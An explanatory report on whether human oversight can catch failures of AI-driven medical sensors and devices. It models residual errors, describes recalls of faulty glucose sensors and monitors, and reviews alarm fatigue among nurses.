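# Is human oversight enough to prevent failures of AI-IoT systems in healthcare and other critical settings?

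## AI-IoT systems and what counts as sufficient oversight

An AI-IoT system combines sensors and other devices with software that has learned from data. IoT stands for Internet of Things, meaning physical equipment (thermometers, pumps, valves, vehicles) that exchanges data over a network. The software interprets the sensor readings, and in some systems it also controls a device. Hospitals use such systems to watch for signs that a patient is getting worse, and to adjust oxygen or insulin. Transport, power and manufacturing also use AI-IoT systems.

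All of these systems make mistakes, and as a safeguard, laws and manufacturers often call for a person to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. The paper measures oversight's effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. It also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Whether oversight is enough depends first on where the system can fail.

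### From the sensor to the pump

A hypothetical patient is recovering from surgery on a high-dependency ward. She wears a monitor that measures her heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The monitor sends its readings over the hospital network to a program trained on the records of earlier patients. The program computes a deterioration score, which estimates how likely she is to become critically ill in the next few hours, and recommends a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen shows the score and the recommended dose to a nurse, and an infusion pump delivers the drug.

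The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such equipment. Its non-binding guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides such a device into sensors, a control algorithm and actuators. An actuator, in this case the pump, carries out the algorithm's decision.

The sensor can misread because the patient moves, noise disturbs the signal, or its calibration drifts. It can also accurately measure the wrong quantity. The FDA gives the example of automatic oxygen delivery to newborns. The device should control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so it relies on a pulse oximeter, which estimates saturation from outside the body. The estimate can differ from the arterial value, and pulse oximeters can be less accurate at low saturations, when the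 baby is in danger. A sensor that is accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may be too inaccurate once an algorithm acts on its readings.

The network can lose readings or deliver them late. A late reading looks the same as a fresh one unless the screen shows when it was taken.

The model can be wrong even when every reading is right. It may have been trained on patients unlike this one, or its accuracy may have declined as patients, equipment and treatment came to differ from its training data, which is known as drift. It may also use less information than a clinician would, such as a single measured variable where ordinary care may rest on a full assessment of the patient. Controllers that follow a decision table from clinical guidelines, rather than learning from data, can also make errors. The FDA points out that a table tested with hourly adjustments may behave differently when a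 machine applies it more often.

The nurse may be unable to tell from the display whether the device is adjusting the dose or holding it at a fixed rate. The pump can also start late, deliver a different amount from the one the algorithm set, or reach its maximum rate while the algorithm keeps setting a higher one.

The patient is also part of the chain. Her response to the drug changes from hour to hour and with other treatments. Because the monitor measures the effect of the pump's last action, an error can return as a new input. If the blood pressure sensor reads too low, the program raises the dose and her true pressure climbs. The sensor still reads low, so the program raises the dose again.

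### Approving, supervising and closing the loop

The nurse can have very different jobs with the same equipment. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the program recommends a higher rate and nothing changes until she approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the pump changes the rate by itself while she supervises and can step in. A closed-loop device repeatedly measures, decides and acts without anyone approving each action. The term describes the device rather than the person's role, so a closed-loop pump may have an attentive nurse on the loop or nobody at all. Under any of these arrangements, she overrides a machine decision when she rejects, reverses or interrupts it.

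Writers use these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves human-on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems, but medical devices already act autonomously in treatments that are not low-risk. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation from inside the FDA, includes closed-loop ventilators, closed-loop anaesthesia and automatic insulin delivery among its examples of autonomy.

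*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and adds that approval turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. In a hypothetical case where the program recalculates the dose once a minute, it would make 1,440 decisions a day for each patient. A nursing station with six such patients would receive 8,640 approval requests a day, or one every ten seconds. A hospital can group the requests or require approval only for large changes, but then the pump makes small changes without approval, and the nurse is on the loop for those.

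How much the person can alter matters as much as when she is asked. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, treat the human as an oracle, a term from computability theory for an outside source that a machine consults in the middle of a computation. They distinguish three cases:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the process but cannot otherwise influence its result.
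- In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and then hands over once, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In involved interaction, machine and person pass the problem back and forth, with no limit fixed beforehand.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate trivial monitoring with a driver who may take or ignore the one route that a navigation program proposes. By that reasoning, a nurse who can only accept or refuse a single proposed dose is also a trivial monitor, even though she approves every decision and the hospital can truthfully call the system human-in-the-loop. If the program offered her several doses with their expected effects, her choice would be an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person has more chances to find a problem before the final output. However, it also makes the course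 of the process harder to predict.

The arrangements also differ in what happens when the nurse is too busy to act. If the pump needs the nurse's approval, it stays at the old rate; otherwise it switches to the new one. Neither default is always safe. If the patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the old rate may kill her, and Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review can delay urgent decisions. But the new rate may be wrong, and Agler lists among the risks of autonomy that a device may execute a machine-generated error before the user can interrupt it.

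### Four steps to a successful intervention

Suppose again that the blood pressure reading is falsely low and the program therefore sets too high a dose. Four things have to happen before the nurse can prevent the harm.

The error must be visible to her through evidence she can reach, such as a conflicting reading from an ordinary cuff, or a patient who is alert and warm when the sensor readings suggest shock. She must notice that evidence, correctly conclude that the sensor is wrong and the patient is not in shock, and choose the right response. Finally, she must act before the extra drug does damage, which requires enough time, a working control and the authority to use it.

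The division has good support among researchers who study supervision. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the overseer is capable of acting and that a suitable action exists in the circumstances. Nuclear engineers arrived at a similar division separately. IDHEAS-ECA, a method of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), models any human task through detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. It treats failure of the task as failure of one of these and calculates a probability of human error. A separate NRC review of research in psychology and human factors yielded nearly the same list. Its fifth item, teamwork, also matters on a hospital ward, where a nurse may see and understand an error but correct it too late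 because she must find a doctor before she can change the prescription.

Each step has its own weakness. Alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or not at all to alarms after many that needed no action, affects noticing. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or rely on the absence of a warning despite other available evidence, mainly affects judgement. Frameworks like those of Gaube and the NRC identify where an overseer can fail, but how often she does fail has to be measured.

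### Counting the errors that remain

Since every step has to succeed, the chances multiply:

errors left = machine errors × (1 − P(noticed) × P(judged correctly) × P(acted in time)) + correct decisions wrongly overridden

P(noticed) accounts for whether an error is visible. If only nine in ten errors leave a trace the nurse could find, P(noticed) cannot exceed 0.9, however attentive she is. Each later probability is conditional on the step before, so P(judged correctly) covers only errors she has noticed, and P(acted in time) covers only those she has also judged correctly.

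In a hypothetical example, a nurse reviews 10,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. She notices 80% of the wrong ones, judges 75% of those correctly, and acts in time on 90% of the ones she judges correctly. She therefore catches 54 errors (100 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9), and 46 get through. She also overrides 0.3% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, which adds about 30 errors. Although she does each step fairly well, her review reduces the total only from 100 errors to about 76.

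Improving the weakest step, correct judgement, would help most. Raising it from 75% to 90% would increase the number caught from 54 to about 65, while perfect speed would increase it only to 60. Catching 90 of the 100 would require a success rate of nearly 97% at each of the three steps.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) contains an equation of the same shape for an automatic checker that corrects statements about chemistry. The first term is the share of wrong statements that the checker misses or fails to repair. The second is the share of correct statements that it wrongly flags and then spoils. With an initial error rate of 22%, detection of 82% and successful repair of 97%, the equation predicted a final error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. This is decent support for the arithmetic, but not for any figure about nurses, since no human did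 the checking. In the same paper, when the checker flagged errors without supplying the correct value, detection could rise with no gain in accuracy. On a ward, an alarm that alerts a nurse to a problem without helping her identify it may well have the same effect.

Detection and correction can also be varied separately. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the US food-assistance programme, with software flagging suspect benefit payments and human reviewers correcting them. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if the software detected 60% of the detectable errors, and 21 did if it detected all of them. The number also rose from 17 to 21 when detection was held at 80% and the reviewers' success rate increased from 60% to 100%. This symmetry is a result of how the simulation works, not a finding about people, but it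 is a useful corrective to the habit of improving detection without improving the response. Even perfect detection did not reduce the types of error that the software was unable to detect.

The second term of the formula, the wrong overrides, is easy to forget. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every machine error. She would also throw away 9,900 correct recommendations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the trade-off exact with a standard model of detection:

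P(miss) = Φ(a − b√I)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the size of the error, I is the precision of the evidence, and a is a threshold that rises as the overseer tolerates fewer false alarms. Suppose b√I is 2.5. An overseer who accepts false alarms on 5% of the correct cases will detect about 80% of the errors. If she accepts only 1%, detection falls to about 57%, with the same eyesight and evidence. A detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. In the ward example, wrongly overriding 1% of the correct recommendations instead of 0.3% would add 99 mistakes and bring the total to 145, which is worse than having no overseer.

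The formula counts mistakes but not how serious they are. It also counts a correct decision as correct even if it arrives late, so the harm done by waiting for approval in a human-in-the-loop system has to be counted separately. Multiplying the rate of noticing from a study of alarms by the rate of correct judgement from a study of X-rays gives a rough guide at best, because the probabilities are conditional and the two studies involve different errors.

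### When one fault misleads both

So far the nurse has had the same chance of noticing every error, but her chance will often vary because she and the program may depend on the same information. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two safeguards at once. Suppose the program reads blood pressure from a faulty sensor, and the nurse checks its recommendation against a screen that shows the same sensor's reading. The recommendation will look reasonable to her, and she will approve it even if she is alert and well trained.

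Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from a faulty sensor of this kind, and the nurse has no other evidence to check them against. The nurse catches none of those 20 and 54% of the other 80, or about 43. That leaves about 57 uncaught errors. Adding the 30 wrong overrides brings the total to about 87, up from 76.

If a second nurse were added and the two judged independently, each catching 54%, they would together leave about 21 of the original 100 errors. With the shared fault they leave about 37, because the 20 that come from the sensor pass both of them. Any number of nurses looking at the same screen would still miss those 20, and each nurse would add wrong overrides. The detection model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* adds the precision of human inspection to that of an automatic checker, which is valid because the model assumes the two sources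 are independent. That assumption fails when a nurse and a program rely on the same sensor. The average is also misleading about who is harmed, because a faulty sensor tends to produce consecutive errors on the same patient.

An automated device and the person overseeing it can fail together even when every component works. The FDA describes a device that holds a vital sign steady by adjusting the treatment, so the ordinary monitor never sounds its alarm. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, the pump gradually raises the drug dose and her blood pressure stays normal. Without automatic control, the falling pressure would set off the alarm, or the nurse would notice having to keep increasing the dose. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display how much it is delivering and how much it has delivered.

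In such cases, it helps to check a separate source of evidence, such as a manual cuff, a blood sample or the patient's appearance. The food-assistance simulation gives some idea of how much this can help. When reviewers examined ordinary cases that the software had not flagged as well as flagged ones, 25 jurisdictions met the target, even when the software detected only 60% of the detectable errors. When they reviewed only flagged cases, 21 met it, even with perfect detection. The simulation involved payments rather than patients, and extra review costs money, but the comparison favours adding a second source of information over improving the first.

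### Three standards of sufficiency

Whether the nurse who reduces 100 errors to 76 is a sufficient safeguard depends on the comparison, and at least three are in use.

The first criterion is whether the person with the AI does better than the AI alone, and the second is whether the person with the AI does no worse than the person alone. Both appear in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The third is whether residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied, is below a stated tolerable level. Agler gives the regulator's version when she calls for mitigations that reduce the risks of autonomy "to an acceptable level", though she gives no number for that level in her slides.

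A system can pass one of these and fail another. The four invented systems below differ only in the machine and the difficulty of the work. All have the same nurse, who catches 54% of machine errors and wrongly overrides 0.3% of correct decisions. The tolerable level is 50 errors in 10,000.

| System | AI alone | Nurse alone | Nurse with AI | Better than AI alone? | No worse than nurse alone? | At most 50 errors? |
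|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 76 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 100 | 60 | 76 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 5 | 200 | 32 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 20 | 30 | 39 | No | No | Yes |

In system B the overseer reduces the machine's errors, but patients would still have been better off if the hospital had never bought it. In system C oversight adds errors, because the machine makes so few that the nurse's occasional wrong overrides outnumber the errors she catches. At her rates, she breaks even with a machine that makes about 55 errors in 10,000 and, by this count, does net harm with a more accurate one. In system D the overseer and the machine together do worse than either would alone, but they still meet the tolerable level.

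The count could mislead in system C if some errors are more serious than others. If the machine's five errors were fatal overdoses and the nurse's thirty were short delays, the nurse would be worth having despite the count. The third standard can account for this because risk includes severity, but the first two can do so only if someone weights the errors by severity before comparing them.

Experimental evidence shows that oversight can meet one of the first two standards and fail the other. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the first block, participants with the AI were right about 81% of the time, worse than the AI alone. In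 the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than the unassisted judgements that half of them had given before seeing its advice. Accuracy with the AI had fallen to 58% by the last block.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight may count as successful if it meets either standard. That seems too generous, because a system that is always wrong is easy to outperform. The last block would count as a success even though the same people did better without the AI. The experiment was small, it tested only one part of a diagnosis in quiet surroundings, and few hospitals would keep an AI that had become this bad. Still, it is sound enough evidence that meeting the first standard does not guarantee meeting the second.

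Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that people and AI together outperform either alone. They treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when the machine fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) discusses the criticism that there is little evidence anyone can yet achieve this reliably, and describes the research on oversight as mixed. More fundamentally, critics ask why experts should be expected to correct systems that are often designed to outperform them. An overseer does not need to be better than the machine on average, but she does need to be right in enough of the cases where it is wrong and leave it alone in the others. She is most likely to manage that when she knows something the machine does not, so the case for relying on her is much weaker when both depend on the same sensors.

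Each standard suits a different decision. The first applies when a hospital already uses an AI and is deciding whether to keep a nurse checking it. The second applies when a hospital is deciding whether to introduce the AI, because its patients currently depend on the nurse alone. The third applies when a regulator is deciding whether the whole arrangement is safe enough, and the overseer is then only one of the relevant safeguards. For example, the FDA suggests that a closed-loop device delivering oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, whatever its algorithm computes. Such a limit works even when nobody is watching, and it can make a system's risk tolerable even if the overseer would fail the first two standards.

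## Faulty sensor readings and hidden device errors

Unlike a fixed limit on oxygen, a nurse can only respond to what she sees, and some device errors leave nothing to see.

Suppose a monitor shows a normal blood pressure. If a broken sensor is as likely as a healthy patient to produce that display, the display gives the nurse no information about whether the sensor is broken. In the detection formula from the previous section, the evidence then has no precision (I = 0), and P(miss) becomes Φ(a), the share of correct cases that she leaves alone. An overseer who accepts false alarms on 5% of correct cases will therefore catch 5% of the hidden errors, the same share she would catch by rejecting 5% of screens at random.

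An error can stay hidden because a sensor is biased, data are old or missing, a model has drifted, or a device shows a wrong position or measurement as though it were exact. Several of the devices below contain no learned model, but AI-IoT systems take their inputs from similar devices.

### A glucose sensor that reads low

Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor on the arm or abdomen that sends readings to a phone. They use the readings to decide when to eat, which raises glucose, and when to take insulin, which lowers it.

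On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The company had found the problem in internal testing, traced it to one of several production lines and corrected the cause. About 3 million sensors from that line were in the US, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none of them in the US.

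The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists reports of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. On 4 February the FDA placed the recall in Class I, its most serious category. The reports do not establish that a false reading caused each injury or death. They also do not give an injury rate, because the 3 million sensors are only those in the US, while the November reports came from around the world.

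This was a manufacturing fault in a sensor, not a model error. Abbott said its readers and phone apps were unaffected, so they presumably displayed the wrong numbers as they received them.

A hypothetical user has a true glucose of 190 mg/dL, which is high, but her sensor reads 62, which is low. Low glucose can make a person lose consciousness, so she eats something sweet and skips her next insulin dose, and her true glucose climbs to 260. If the sensor then reads 85, she concludes that the treatment worked. If it still reads low, she eats again. A less attentive user who ignored the sensor and took her usual insulin would have come to less harm.

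A finger-prick test would have shown her a reading of about 190, because it measures glucose in a drop of blood with a separate meter that the sensor's defect cannot affect. Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, citing NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who repeatedly went to emergency care because her sensor warned of low glucose. A finger-prick test at the hospital showed a normal level.

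But users have little reason to run this test routinely, because the FDA describes these sensors as a replacement for blood glucose testing in treatment decisions, unless otherwise indicated. Abbott advised people to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations, but a user must first suspect a mismatch. In WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), endocrinologist Vandhna Sharma advises checking every low reading with a finger-prick. This stricter rule is better because it does not depend on suspicion, but it does not cover readings that are wrongly normal. If a user's true glucose is 250 and the sensor reads 120, she would not be told to test, although she may need insulin. A test at a set time would reveal the error.

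The sensor and the meter can also disagree when both are working correctly. According to WTOP, the sensor measures glucose in the fluid around cells, and its readings can lag behind a blood meter's by up to 15 minutes. A brief gap after a meal may therefore be normal, but a large gap that persists suggests a fault.

The finger-prick meter may be at fault. North Channel Star's *FDA warns risks of using TRUE METRIX blood glucose monitoring system* (2026) reprints a bulletin about a meter that displays the same error code for glucose above 600 mg/dL and for a test strip problem. By 16 January 2026, the manufacturer had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the issue. An imperfect second source can still be useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. But when two sources disagree, the user may need a third, such as a laboratory blood test, to find out which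 is wrong.

Adding a second device of the same kind may not reveal a sensor error. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites research in which pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen more often in Black patients. A second oximeter on another finger may well repeat the error, because it estimates oxygen in the same way. A laboratory measurement of arterial blood would reveal the error.

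### Old readings, missing readings and the wrong patient

A frozen screen keeps showing the last reading as though it were current. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0920-2026* (2025) reproduces the recall record for a Mindray central monitoring workstation that can freeze in one hardware configuration. A patient's blood pressure could fall while the number on such a screen stayed the same. If the screen also showed a running clock, staff could notice the freeze when the clock stopped. They could also notice it by checking the patient or a bedside monitor that works independently of the workstation.

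A reading can also be recent and accurate but belong to another patient. Nova Biomedical (2026) warned hospitals about its StatStrip glucose meter, which nurses use for one patient after another. When a nurse scans a patient's barcode, the previous patient's details may stay on the screen. If the nurse accepts them, the new result goes into the wrong record, and a doctor may give insulin to someone who does not need it. The company had received 24 reports of the fault by early August, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), although the hospital had seen no cases. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the FDA has since put this recall in its most serious category and advised hospitals to use another meter, if they have one, until a software update arrives.

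The Ohio hospital told staff to compare the name on the meter with the scanned identification after every scan. The nurse at the bedside can do this, but a doctor who opens the record an hour later sees only a plausible number, with no sign that it came from someone else, and would have to repeat the test to find the error. The FDA lists a similar problem from June 2026 in a GE electrocardiograph, a machine that records the heart's electrical activity (ECG). One of its screens could fail to close and leave the previous patient's data in place for the next patient.

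Missing data can be harder to detect than wrong data, as a fault in a Philips heart-monitoring service shows. Patients wear a monitor at home, and software identifies possible abnormal rhythms. A cardiology technician reviews these events and decides which to report to the patient's doctor. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events that arrived between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included episodes that the software had identified as atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be fatal). The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault.

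According to the FDA's recall record, a disabled analysis step in the software caused the failure. Philips (2025) called it a software configuration issue and said it had found the problem proactively while acting on signals from post-market surveillance. The company also said the service was working normally again.

The algorithm had flagged these rhythms, but the events did not reach the people the service employed to check them. A patient's doctor could therefore receive a report with nothing alarming in it, and reading it more carefully would not have helped. Comparing the number of events received for review with the number technicians saw could have exposed the loss. For example, if the service received 10,000 events and technicians saw 9,400, 600 would be missing. Regularly sending a test event with a known result through the system would serve the same purpose.

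Data loss is less dangerous when the display shows it. According to the FDA, GE HealthCare warned in April 2026 of a fault that can interrupt heart and oxygen monitoring. When this happens, the central station shows "NO COMM" or "OFF NETWORK", so a nurse who sees the message knows to check the patient another way. In a different GE system, a software update removed some patients from monitoring. Respiratory Therapy reports that GE knew of no serious injuries or deaths from this as of 29 July 2026. A nurse could find the missing patients by comparing the screen with a separate list of everyone who should be on it.

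### A model that has drifted

A deterioration score of 0.7 looks the same on the screen whether or not the model that produced it is still accurate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a prediction model that the Veterans Health Administration, which provides healthcare to US veterans, deployed nationally. Over time, the model's false positives increased and its positive predictive value, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, declined. Researchers in a separate study found uneven drift in a model that predicts acute kidney injury and showed that updating the model could improve its performance.

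An individual nurse would struggle to notice such a decline. Suppose the share of a model's alerts that are correct falls from 40% to 25%. If she follows up ten alerts, she should expect four correct ones before the drift and two or three after it. But by chance, she would see two or fewer about 17% of the time before the drift, and four or more about 22% of the time after it. Across 400 alerts, the hospital should expect 160 correct ones before the drift and 100 after it, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

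The independent evidence here is what later happened to the patients, such as whether laboratory tests confirmed a kidney injury. It has to come from many patients, and treatment makes it harder to interpret, because an alert that leads a doctor to prevent an injury may later look like a false alarm. Neither of the two findings on drift shows that drift injured anyone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that retrospective audits commonly assess only the model's performance or the clinical decision, without following patients further.

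### A wrong position on the surgeon's screen

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

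By then, the system had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Since the change, Reuters found, the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one reported case, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

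Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. A lawyer for one told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review those records or verify the allegations. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

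The increase from eight reports to at least 100 cannot establish that AI caused the injuries. Reports to the FDA may be incomplete and are not meant to determine the cause of an accident. They also do not include the number of operations in which nothing went wrong. The rate rose from fewer than three reports a year (eight in three years) to roughly 25 a year (100 in four years). If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, the same underlying risk would produce that increase. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that such reports rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, data transfer, workflow and user.

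Reuters cites an Acclarent post saying that TruDi's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. A navigation system can also show an instrument in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to AI, for example if the patient's head moves relative to the scan. The reports are good grounds for an investigation, but they don't establish whether the AI was at fault.

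Whatever the cause, a surgeon who sees the instrument marked at a precise but wrong point may have no reason to doubt it. She can test the system by touching the instrument to a landmark she can identify through the endoscope, a thin camera, and checking whether the screen shows it there. When she cannot see a landmark, a new X-ray or scan with the instrument in place would provide a separate check. An error is easier to catch when the raw evidence is beside the machine's interpretation. One report to the FDA alleges that prenatal ultrasound software mislabeled fetal body parts, and a trained operator could check those labels against the image.

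Incorrect readings can look as exact as correct ones. React Health's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) describes a breathing device that may report incorrect therapy pressure statistics when one setting is on. A separate pressure gauge would show whether the statistics were correct.

### When the second source has to arrive

The faster an error does harm, the sooner an overseer needs evidence from another source. Abbott warned of wrong treatment decisions after false readings "over an extended period", so a few finger-prick tests a day may expose a bad glucose sensor soon enough. With one test every six hours, a fault that begins at a random moment lasts three hours on average before the next test. A surgeon working near an artery needs the other evidence before her next movement. Checking patient outcomes can reveal drift in time to protect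 later patients, but not the first ones it affects.

Overseers should not wait for a display to look suspicious before checking it, because a hidden error leaves the display looking normal. Human oversight can be enough to guard against a faulty reading only if the overseer has a timely second source that does not share the fault, and consults it at set times or before any action that could do serious harm.

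## False alarms, missed warnings and long monitoring shifts

A nurse with several patients cannot keep checking each of them against a second source, so for most of a shift she relies on alarms to know where to look. A monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement or a risk score crosses a threshold. That threshold determines both how many emergencies the monitor misses and how often it gives a false alarm.

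### What an alarm threshold trades

In a hypothetical example, a ward has 10,000 monitoring periods, and patients deteriorate in 100 of them. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it sounds in 90 of those 100. It also sounds in 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. The nurse hears 585 alarms, and only about 15% are real.

This monitor is not especially bad. Most of its alarms are false because deterioration is rare:

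share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of periods in which a patient deteriorates. If p rose from 1% to 10%, as it might on a ward with sicker patients, the same monitor would produce 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two in three alarms would be true.

A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor then misses more real emergencies. The table below applies the earlier detection formula, P(miss) = Φ(a − b√I), to the invented ward. It keeps b√I at 2.93, to match the monitor just described, and changes only the threshold.

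| False-alarm rate | Deteriorations caught | Deteriorations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 10 | 81% |

The best row depends on how often the nurse responds to alarms. If she answered every alarm, the 10% row would protect the most patients, but she would make 990 unnecessary trips. If frequent false alarms at the 5% setting led her to answer only 60% of all alarms, and she could not tell beforehand which were real, she would reach 54 of the 100 deteriorating patients. She would reach 73 if she answered every alarm at the 1% setting. A less sensitive monitor can therefore be safer, provided that false alarms do make staff respond less often.

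### Alarm loads on wards and in control rooms

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites the international standard for medical alarms, which defines an actionable alarm as one that requires someone to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration. Frequent non-actionable alarms can lead to alarm fatigue, the slow or absent response described earlier.

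A non-actionable alarm is not always false. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) gives the example of a brief drop in oxygen that the monitor measures correctly but that passes without treatment. Other papers use "non-actionable" and "false" interchangeably, so a claim that 90% of alarms are "false" may mean only that 90% needed no action.

Hospital monitors produce large numbers of alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from oxygen monitors in a Kenyan neonatal unit. The median baby had nine audible alarms an hour, and the highest hourly count was 201. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, with a maximum of 1,503.

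*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review, reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier observational studies, and up to 94% in more recent syntheses. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method* puts the share of intensive care alarms that do need action below 23%, so the invented ward's 15% is fairly typical.

Chemical plants and refineries have had the same problem, and their engineers have set limits. The two main documents are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as very likely acceptable for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the maximum manageable rate at about two every ten minutes, or 300 a day. More than ten in ten minutes is an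 alarm flood, during which operators are likely to miss some alarms.

If an intensive care nurse had two patients with 820 alarms a day each, they would together produce 1,640 a day, or one every 53 seconds. That is more than five times the industrial maximum. In the Kenyan unit, a nurse with three typical babies would hear about 27 alarms an hour, compared with a maximum of 12.

The comparison makes industry look somewhat better than it should, because ISA-18.2 uses "alarm" only for conditions that need a timely response, while the ward figures include every alert from the monitor. But 23% of 820 is still about 190 alarms per patient per day. At that upper estimate, two patients would put the nurse over the limit of 300 even if their monitors produced no other alerts. She also has to wash, medicate and move her patients between alarms, whereas a control-room operator's main job is to watch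 the plant.

In the Kenyan unit, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay before each alarm sounded would have suppressed these 493,577 alarms and postponed the other 71,836. Whether that would be safe depends on how deep the brief drops were and how often they recurred in the same baby.

### Slower responses and harm to patients

Staff often respond poorly to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) observed intensive care nurses before and after they received a manual on handling alarms. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before the manual and 47% after. They silenced, ignored or deactivated the others without investigating, or came late. Most alarms need no action, so many of these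 responses probably did no harm.

Response times are more informative when researchers separate actionable alarms, which need a nurse's response, from the rest. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018) tested a smartwatch that helped nurses sort their alarms. The median response time to actionable alarms was 8.1 minutes without the watch and 3.3 minutes with it, and the longest delay without it was 63 minutes. Nurses without the watch responded faster to non-actionable alarms, with a median of 3.6 minutes, than to actionable ones. The paper attributes the faster responses with the watch to the lower mental effort of checking each alarm. If that is right, nurses were slow partly because they didn't know what an alarm meant, and not only because they had stopped listening.

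A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) said that when the same alarm kept sounding for a patient admitted days earlier, "I would just press the button to silence it." *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports that after a children's unit introduced continuous monitors, nurses ignored the beeping, moved the alarm limits or turned the alarms off. About half of the surveyed caregivers said they never heard an alarm during their child's stay.

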